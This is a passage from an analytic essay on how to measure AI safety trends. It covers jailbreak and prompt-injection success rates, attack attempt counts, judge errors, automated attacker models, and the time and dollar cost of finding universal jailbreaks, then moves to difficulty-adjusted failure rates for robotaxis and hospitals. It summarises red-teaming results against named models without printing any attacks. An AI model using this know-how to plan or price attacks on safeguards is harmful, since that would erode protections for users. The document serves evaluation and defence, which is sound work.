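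A rate of 5% means little until the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had, what access, how much skill, and what counted as success. The number of attempts is the easiest to put into figures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attempt that succeeds 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. The number of attempts also changes how large an improvement looks. Suppose a new release cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 2% to 0.5%:

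| Attempts allowed | Old release | New release | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 55% |
| 500 | 100% | 92% | 8% |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that many published success rates count a harmful request as a success if any attempt succeeded, while others allow only one attempt per request. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but their method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. With 392 attempts, even a method with a 1% success rate per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

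Chouldechova and colleagues also tried using no method at all. They put plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, and in one configuration it complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on the same model, and most had stayed below 60%. (The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

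Real attempts are rarely independent, so an analyst can't calculate the attack success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one. For example, two chatbots could each fail 1% of single attempts across 100 harmful requests. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, while the second always fails on one request and never on the others. After 100 attempts at each request, attackers would succeed on about 63 requests with the first chatbot and one with the second.

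SuperAlign, an AI security site, quotes Anthropic's prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, which show this kind of variation. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% after about 25 attempts. Some situations were evidently much harder to exploit than others, and only a test with 200 attempts could have shown how many.

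What a model can access matters as much. In the same results, the model resisted all the attacks when it worked on code through a text terminal, even with 200 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's models, which rarely failed against attacks in the chat itself but failed more often against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. Connecting a model to more tools could therefore raise the overall attack success rate without any change to the model.

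Testers also have to state which safeguards were on. Additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 to 57.1%. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that screen conversations in its products, so those scores apply to the model alone.

#### What counts as success

A request can be on a list of harmful prompts without being harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test compliance with OpenAI's ban on political activities. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was clearly acceptable. A model that handled all ten sensibly would still have had a high attack success rate.

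The judge that labels the responses can also make equally safe systems look different, even if its overall accuracy is published. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second. They recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

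*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tests three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of the same five judge models agree. This makes the three models' success rates much easier to compare. However, the judges reviewed only attacks that a first check had marked as successful, so they could remove false positives but couldn't find successes the check had missed.

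### Keeping an old attack set and adding a stronger one

An old attack set shows whether known weaknesses have come back, and a newer, stronger set shows whether the defence works on anything else. OpenAI published both for several generations of its models. The scores give the share of prompt injections that each model resisted:

| | Known attacks through connected services | Stronger attacks through search and other tools |
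|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures fell by 92% on the known attacks but by only 25% on the stronger ones. 43% of the stronger attacks still worked, even though results on the known attacks alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, results on the known attacks barely changed because there was no room left to improve, while failures on the stronger attacks fell by 70%. The two sets also cover different tools, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap between their results.

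By September 2026 OpenAI had retired both sets as saturated. Its main replacement is GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. An automated attacker goes out of date more slowly than a list of attacks because it can look for weaknesses in each new model. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content, up from 96.23%, so failures fell by 94%. On direct attacks Astra scored 99.99%, which OpenAI already calls saturated, only a month after it added GPT-Red results to its system cards.

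OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training to make its models more robust, so these figures may partly reflect Astra having learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, provided an outside check with 1,810 attacks from competitions held in the first months of 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a fall of 69%. That is still a large improvement, and I would put more weight on it than on the 94%. But these attacks are older than either model, so the result doesn't show how Astra would do against people who had studied it. Astra was also tested with its safeguards enabled, which would exaggerate the gain if Sol's were not.

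OpenAI takes a similar precaution in its jailbreak tests. Half the prompts in its fixed set come from an attacker model that it kept out of training. It also kept out the attackers in its multi-turn test, which adjust their approach during a conversation. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too, which suggests its robustness extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

Scores against an automated attacker show a trend in safety only if the attacker stays the same. Developers keep improving their attackers, so a model's score can drop from one report to the next because the attacker got better. Developers can address this by applying the bridging design described earlier to attackers instead of tests. They have to preserve the attacker itself, along with its number of attempts and its judge, because replaying its old prompts would turn the test back into a fixed set of prompts.

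The multi-turn test also becomes less reliable as the number of attempts grows. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt, so it fails if the judge wrongly flags even one safe answer. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a perfectly safe model would fail about 10% of the time with 100 attempts and 63% with 1,000. OpenAI expected more variance with more attempts, and in July described its results on this test as "directional rather than definitive".

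### Measuring how much effort an attack takes

If a determined attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, the success rate stays close to 100% and shows no trend. Testers can instead measure how long the attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert looked for a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and over seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

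The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as an improvement "between model generations". That is broader than the evidence. The institute doesn't name the two models, so they may come from different developers, and its other comparisons show how much that can matter. Davies gives these approximate times:

| Comparison | Harder to attack | Easier to attack |
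|---|---|---|
| Same model, different requests | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Recent models from different developers | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

The choice of request alone changes the time by a factor of 30, so a trend in effort has to be measured within one type of harm. The institute notes that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and requests the testers choose.

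Chance could also account for much of a 40-fold difference between two searches. If a tester were equally likely to find an attack in every hour of work, search times would vary so much that a ratio of 42 between two single searches would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. That model doesn't quite fit, because the expert used an already public weakness on the first system but needed a new attack for the second, which explains some of the increase. If someone published the seven-hour attack, others might be able to repeat it in minutes until the developer fixed the weakness.

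Testers learn, which has the opposite effect and lowers the figure. If the institute's experts had become twice as fast between the two tests, an expert with unchanged skill would have needed about 80 times as long on the second model as on the first. The adjusted figure would better measure the safeguards, but the unadjusted one more closely reflects the present danger because real attackers learn too.

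Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and more recent results are hard to compare with earlier ones. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. Those times don't form a trend with the seven hours from 2025, because the type of harm is different and the jailbreaks had to keep working through long agent tasks. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, but nobody has a reliable way to convert GPU hours into hours of expert work.

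#### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated toolkit that combines known attack components and applies them to four models under the same conditions. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding an attack that was universal in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

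A standard toolkit avoids the problem of testers who learn, and FAR.AI can run it again on each new release. A search that finds nothing still gives a lower bound on the cost of finding an attack. By the 3/n rule, testers who spend $42,000 without success can be 95% confident that finding an attack costs more than $14,000 on average. A trend in dollars needs to be reported with the number of attempts, because if the price of running models halves, so does the cost of an attack, even with the same safeguards.

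The toolkit represents an attacker with little expertise. FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything in the toolkit, yet the UK institute's experts had broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards in every round before launch. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks those experts reported, which may explain part of the difference, but the experts' skill probably explains much of it.

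### Modelling the gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) accounted for attacker skill by using language models as the attackers. They measured the capability of both attackers and targets by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four automated attack methods, on 50 harmful requests with up to 25 attempts at each.

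Each score s, as a fraction of 1, is first converted to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). The *capability gap* is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. The typical relationship across targets was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The predicted attack success rate is 31% when attacker and target are equally capable (a gap of zero), 72% when the attacker is one unit ahead, and 7% when it is one unit behind. This relationship is close to an item response model in which the attacker's capability sets the difficulty.

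The formula lets an analyst account for a change of attacker. Suppose a developer tests last year's model against an equally capable attacker and this year's model against an attacker one unit ahead of it. The formula predicts that the attack success rate will rise from 31% to 72% even if the safeguards are no worse than typical for models of that capability. If the measured rate rises only to 50%, the new model resisted better than expected.

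The prediction can be far off for an individual model. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores implied, perhaps because of unusually heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the forecast. A better attack method also shifts the curve, and a model trained specifically to attack could be stronger than its MMLU-Pro score suggests.

In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between capability and robustness, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, report an R² of 0.83 for their targets after excluding the four outliers. Their targets ranged from very small models to leading ones, which makes a correlation easier to see. The competition attacks also came from people, who may exploit weaknesses that automated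 methods miss. The institute's result seems more relevant for comparing successive releases of leading models. The institute attributes the improvement it saw mainly to developers' investment in safeguards.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the formula to forecast how often human testers will succeed, treating a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. The predicted success rate is 64% against a target that scores 0.80 and 11% against one that scores 0.95. A fixed score poorly describes people who learn, share discoveries and work for hours on one system, and the institute's experts were still getting past safeguards in 2026. But if the forecast is even partly right, human testers' success rates will fall as models become more capable, even if the safeguards don't improve. Part of that fall would mean only that the testers hadn't kept up with the models, and an attacker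 using the newest models might do much better.

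## How adjustment goes wrong, and how to report the result

Adjusting for harder roads, longer tasks or stronger attackers depends on a measure of difficulty. If that measure is wrong, the adjustment can hide a real improvement or create a false one, and the result will look just as precise as a correct one.

### Noisy difficulty labels

Suppose the imaginary fleet's software never changes. In both years, supervisors intervene 0.10 times per 1,000 easy miles and 1.00 times per 1,000 hard miles, but the hard share of the fleet's million miles rises from 10% to 50%. The company labels roads automatically and mislabels 20% of the easy miles and 20% of the hard ones.

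In year 1, 720,000 of the miles labelled easy are actually easy and 20,000 are hard, with 72 + 20 = 92 interventions. In year 2, 400,000 are actually easy and 100,000 are hard, with 40 + 100 = 140 interventions.

| Interventions per 1,000 miles | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled easy | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Labelled hard | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Raw rate | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Standardised with the noisy labels | 0.19 | 0.42 |
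| Standardised with correct labels | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Because each label covers a larger share of hard miles than before, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the software had become more than twice as bad on both kinds of road. Standardisation removes only 0.13 of the 0.36 rise that the harder roads caused. If the software had improved by 40%, as in the original example, the standardised rate would still have risen by 33%.

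More data make this error more convincing. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with only 40% of the variation in the ratings reflecting the real temperature, a false link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make such false findings more common, because the leftover effect of heat stays the same size while the margin of error shrinks.

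A system that had really got worse could produce the same stratum rates as noisy labels do, so the rates alone can't show which is the cause. To check for label noise, the analyst should have someone label a sample of the miles again. If two independent labels are each wrong 20% of the time, they will disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of miles.

Analysts who know the error rate can correct for it. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that this removes the bias but makes the estimate more variable. With an error rate e in both directions,

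hard events = ((1 − e) × events labelled hard − e × events labelled easy) / (1 − 2e)

and the same formula gives the hard miles. For year 2, (0.8 × 410 − 0.2 × 140) / 0.6 = 500 interventions in 500,000 hard miles, which is the correct rate of 1.00. For year 1, the correction also gives 1.00, but the standard error of that rate grows from 10% to about 14%.

The formula assumes that the labels are wrong equally often for miles with and without an intervention. Its result is also sensitive to the assumed error rate. An analyst who assumed 15% instead of 20% would still see the hard-road rate rise from 0.63 to 0.94. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* derives similar formulas for weighted and regression estimates. An analyst can use them to try a range of plausible error rates.

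### The ImageNet replication

Noisy difficulty labels skewed the result of a careful study of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure. To keep the difficulty the same, they matched the new photographs to the originals on *selection frequency*, the share of paid annotators who said a photograph showed the object named in its label. At least ten annotators judged each photograph.

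Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The obvious suspicion was that a decade of developers had tuned their models to the old test. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the newer models lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. Small changes in selection had a large effect:

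| Average selection frequency of the new test | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The original test had a selection frequency of 71%, so the 73% version should have been about equally hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it wasn't, because the matching itself introduced bias. They compare it to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups have identical records, but only about half of the fair coins will land heads on the next flip.

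The candidate photographs came from the photo site Flickr and were less clear on average than the ones in ImageNet. A candidate with a high score was therefore more likely to have been lucky with its annotators. In the simplest model that Engstrom and colleagues give, the matched test is a blend of photographs with the intended difficulty and ordinary candidates:

share of ordinary candidates = k / (n + k)

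Here n is the number of annotators, and k depends on how widely the photographs' true selection frequencies vary. If k = 4, the test contains 29% ordinary candidates with ten annotators and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues showed the photographs from both tests to 40 new annotators, who selected 85.2% of the originals and 80.7% of the replacements. Adjusting for these better measurements reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7, and correcting for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 (±1.5). Recht and colleagues had found that each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The corrected figure was 1.01 (±0.09), so the extra gain may not have been real.

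The new annotators had passed stricter screening, which may be why they selected more photographs from both tests. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also looked for the bias in the original data. When they used only five of the ten annotators for the matching, the gap grew from 12 points to 14. Analysts can run the same check on any difficulty label by deliberately making the labels noisier. If the adjusted result moves, noise is probably already distorting it.

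A developer that replaces leaked safety prompts could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it looks for new prompts with the same measured failure rate, but most of its candidates are easier to refuse than the leaked prompts were. Some candidates will match only because the model happened to fail them during selection. The new test will be easier, so the next model will look safer than it is. To avoid this, the developer should measure the selected prompts again and use only the second measurement to judge their difficulty.

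### Labels that someone gains by changing

Some labelling errors are not random. Since the early 2010s, a US programme has penalised hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days. The expected number of returns depends on the illnesses in patients' records, so recording more illnesses makes a hospital look better. University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* describes a study of 6.3 million admissions, which attributed 63% of the reported improvement to changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals in the programme and by 20% at others.

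*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019) attributes 48% of the decline in readmissions to a change in recording standards. After a further correction, the remaining decline was no larger than at comparison hospitals. So the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions at all hospitals by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

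*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) shows how to recognise this kind of change. On January 1, 2011, the number of secondary diagnoses that a hospital could enter rose from 9 to 24. Recorded illness immediately jumped by 18%, with no jump in patients' ages, and the fuller records were only slightly better at predicting who would return. This suggests that patients had probably not become sicker overnight. Sukul and colleagues recommend more audits of the recorded diagnoses.

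A driving company could benefit in the same way. Relabelling 100,000 of its fleet's easy year 2 miles as hard would lower its ratio of observed to expected interventions from 0.60 to 0.52 without any change in how the cars drove. If software assigns the labels, the company can prevent this by running the same version on every year's logs.

### Difficulty defined by failure

An analyst who labels a case hard because the system failed on it can never find that the system got worse. Every failure then counts as a hard case, so the failure rate on easy cases is always zero, and any rise in failures looks like a larger share of hard cases.

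Partial versions of this mistake are more likely. Suppose a coding agent attempts 1,000 similar tasks in each of two quarters, and its failures double from 100 to 200. Reviewers look for an explanation after each failure, and they mark half of the failed tasks as unusually hard but only 5% of the successful ones. The standardised failure rate then rises from 10% to about 17% instead of 20%, so the labelling hides more than a quarter of the increase.

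The sign to look for is a difference between the labels that people assign with and without knowing the result. Reviewers should label a mixture of failed and successful tasks from the original instructions alone. If they call failed tasks hard much less often than the original reviewers did, knowledge of the failures influenced the original labels. (Failed tasks will still be harder on average, even with perfect labels.)

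### Adjusting for the system's own choices

A car's speed affects how often it gets into trouble, so speed might seem an obvious condition to adjust for. But the software chooses the speed. The table shows two possible new releases on the same roads, with interventions per 1,000 miles:

| | Old software | Cautious release | Fast release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of miles at low speed | 50% | 80% | 20% |
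| Rate at low speed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Rate at high speed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Raw rate | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Rate adjusted to the old speeds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The cautious release needs 26% fewer interventions because it slows down more, and adjusting for speed removes the whole gain. The fast release needs as many interventions as the old software, but the adjusted rate shows a 20% improvement.

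Epidemiologists call this *overadjustment*. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can exaggerate or reverse effects, although epidemiologists often assume that it only makes them look smaller. In the paper's simulated example, women with more education have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women, but adjusting for smoking makes the difference appear to be 13 points. Education reduces smoking, which offsets most of the increase in risk that education causes in other ways, and the adjustment removes that offset. Adjustment shrinks an effect if the part it removes works in the same direction as the rest, and exaggerates or reverses it if the two parts work in opposite directions.

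An analyst should be wary of adjusting for a variable that changes at a software release while the roads or tasks stay the same. For a car, the analyst should adjust for where and when the passenger asked to go, but not for the streets the car chose. For a coding agent, the analyst can adjust for the user's request, but not for the number of steps the agent took or the tools it chose.

Improved software gets used on harder roads, and standardisation itself leaves out the effect of that move. It therefore can't show how many more or fewer failures resulted from releasing the software.

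### Choosing the strata after seeing the results

An operator with a disappointing trend can look for a condition that explains it. Suppose the failure rate rose by 15% and the operator tries ten irrelevant adjustments, each of which randomly moves the result up or down by about 10%. The most favourable of the ten should lower the rate by about 15%, enough to cancel the rise. The operator would then report only that adjustment, and the published result would seem reasonable.

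Analysts can prevent this by writing down the following before they see the failures:

- the claim, and the decision that depends on it
- the event, the unit of exposure and the dates
- the strata, and who or what assigns the labels
- the reference mix
- the records to exclude, and the treatment of conditions that are new
- the size of change that would count as progress or decline

They should give a dated copy to someone outside the company. This turns the evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues propose into a specific set of calculations.

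Sometimes an analyst finds a real problem only after seeing the data. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* argues that controlling for a demonstrated confound should not count as an arbitrary choice. That is fair, but the paper also recovers a published result by controlling for a merely likely confound, and acknowledges that this is "one path in the garden of forking paths". The analyst can publish the planned and revised results side by side, then use the revised method on the next period's data. If the new condition explains the rise in failures, it should still predict failures in the new data.

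### Letting outsiders repeat the analysis

A plan doesn't help much if nobody else can check the calculation. Waymo (2025) publishes data files for researchers, keeps old versions available and explains changes in its data and methods. In its January release, it corrected the dates of three crashes and listed the corrections in the release notes, where readers could see them.

An independent team should ideally repeat the judgements as well as the arithmetic. In the insurance institute's study of Waymo, Teoh and colleagues classified the crash reports themselves. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They also counted the incidents covered by each exclusion rule separately, such as the 88 that were not on public roads, so a reader who disagrees with a rule can see how much it matters.

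The human and Waymo data for 2021 covered different months, so they also repeated the analysis without that year and reached the same conclusions. But they warn that reading every report by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

Outsiders also need exposure data, such as miles driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox that people would probably have reported to the police. Neither company had published its driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate a crash rate for either.

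### A break-even test

Readers often have only two raw rates and an assurance that conditions got harder. They can still work out how much harder the conditions must have become for the assurance to be true. The fleet's rate rose from 0.19 to 0.33. The software improved only if the old version would have exceeded 0.33 in the new conditions, so those conditions must be more than

0.33 / 0.19 = 1.74 times as hard

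for the old software. This assumes that supervision and reporting stayed the same. With 190 and 330 interventions, chance alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 1.45 to 2.08, so a cautious reader would ask for evidence of at least 2.08.

The next step is to ask what change in the mix could produce that factor. Let k be the number of times more failures the old software has per hard mile than per easy mile, and let h₁ and h₂ be the hard shares in the two years. Then

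hardness factor = (1 + h₂ × (k − 1)) / (1 + h₁ × (k − 1))

If 10% of the miles were hard in year 1, the break-even shares for year 2 are:

| Failures per hard mile relative to an easy mile (k) | Hard share needed in year 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | impossible |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 26% |

The fleet had k = 10 and a hard share of 50%, which gives a factor of 2.89, so it passes easily. If hard roads had been only twice as difficult as easy ones, the company would have needed to drive almost entirely on hard roads to pass. A company that refuses to publish its full mileage could at least state k and the two hard shares for an auditor to check.

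The test also works for a falling rate. If the rate drops from 0.33 to 0.19, the software has improved only if the new conditions are more than 0.58 times as hard as the old ones. Passing the test shows that progress is possible, but the analyst still needs evidence of how much the conditions changed.

### What to put in the report

No single figure is enough for every decision, so a report should print them together. This is how it might look for the fleet, with 95% intervals in brackets and invented numbers of injury crashes:

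| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 190 | 330 | Staffing and present workload |
| Injury crashes | 3 | 5 | Deciding whether to restrict or stop the service |
| Raw rate per 1,000 miles | 0.19 (0.16–0.22) | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | Tracking the overall service |
| Standardised rate, year-1 mix | 0.19 (0.16–0.22) | 0.11 (0.09–0.13) | Judging whether the software improved |
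| Easy-road rate | 0.10 (0.08–0.12) | 0.06 (0.04–0.08) | Permission to drive on easy roads |
| Hard-road rate | 1.00 (0.80–1.20) | 0.60 (0.53–0.67) | Permission to drive on hard roads |
| Hard share of miles | 10% | 50% | Explaining the raw rate |
| Share of miles in conditions absent the year before | not applicable | 0% | Judging how much driving the standardised rate covers |

The intervals cover only chance variation in the counts. Errors in the labels could be much larger, so the report should also give the disagreement rate from a second round of labelling and the standardised rate under a different reference mix.

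If 30% of the driving were in new conditions, the standardised rate would describe at most the other 70%. The report should show the events and miles in the new conditions separately, even if there are too few for a useful rate. Waymo's reporting is a good model in most respects. It gives crash rates by city and severity, with human benchmarks and 95% intervals. But its charts leave out cities where it has too few miles for a statistical comparison. These are usually the newest cities, where readers have the most reason to look for problems.

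Percentages also need counts beside them. Waymo reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than its human benchmark, a difference of 87 crashes. That implies about seven crashes against an expected 94, so even two or three more next year would noticeably change Waymo's own crash rate.

The company should choose which figure takes priority based on the decision it faces, and should do so before it has the results. A lower standardised rate is a good reason to replace the old software with the new version, but not to ignore a rise in injuries or to enter a district where the hard-road rate is still too high.

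### Does improvement excuse more harm?

The company might defend its 330 interventions by pointing out that the software improved by 40%. The strength of this defence depends on who would otherwise have driven the hard miles. If human drivers would have caused more harm on those roads, the expansion may have made the city safer even though the fleet's failures increased. Waymo makes a similar argument when it estimates that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

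Judging operators only by raw counts would also give them a reason to avoid difficult work. A hospital could lower its death rate by turning away the sickest patients, and a robotaxi company could lower its crash rate by refusing to serve busy districts. If the system is better than the alternative in those cases, avoiding them does harm that the operator's figures don't include.

However, the company chose to drive on harder roads, and it doesn't help someone hurt there that the previous version would have been worse. A company that uses every improvement to take on harder conditions could report falling standardised rates for years without any fall in the number of injuries.

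The expected count can also make the company's record look better than it is. The old software would have needed 550 interventions on the year-2 roads, so the company could say that its new software avoided 220. But it had never planned to drive the old software on so many hard roads. The realistic alternatives were to use human drivers or drive fewer hard miles. For an AI agent, the alternative may be that nobody attempts the task. In that case, all the damage from its failures and all the benefits of its successes are additional.

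An adjusted trend therefore isn't enough to justify rising harm. The company also has to show that the expansion was better than the realistic alternatives. With the new software, it could have raised the hard share from 10% to 24% without increasing interventions per mile. Going from 24% to 50% was a separate decision that the 40% improvement doesn't justify.
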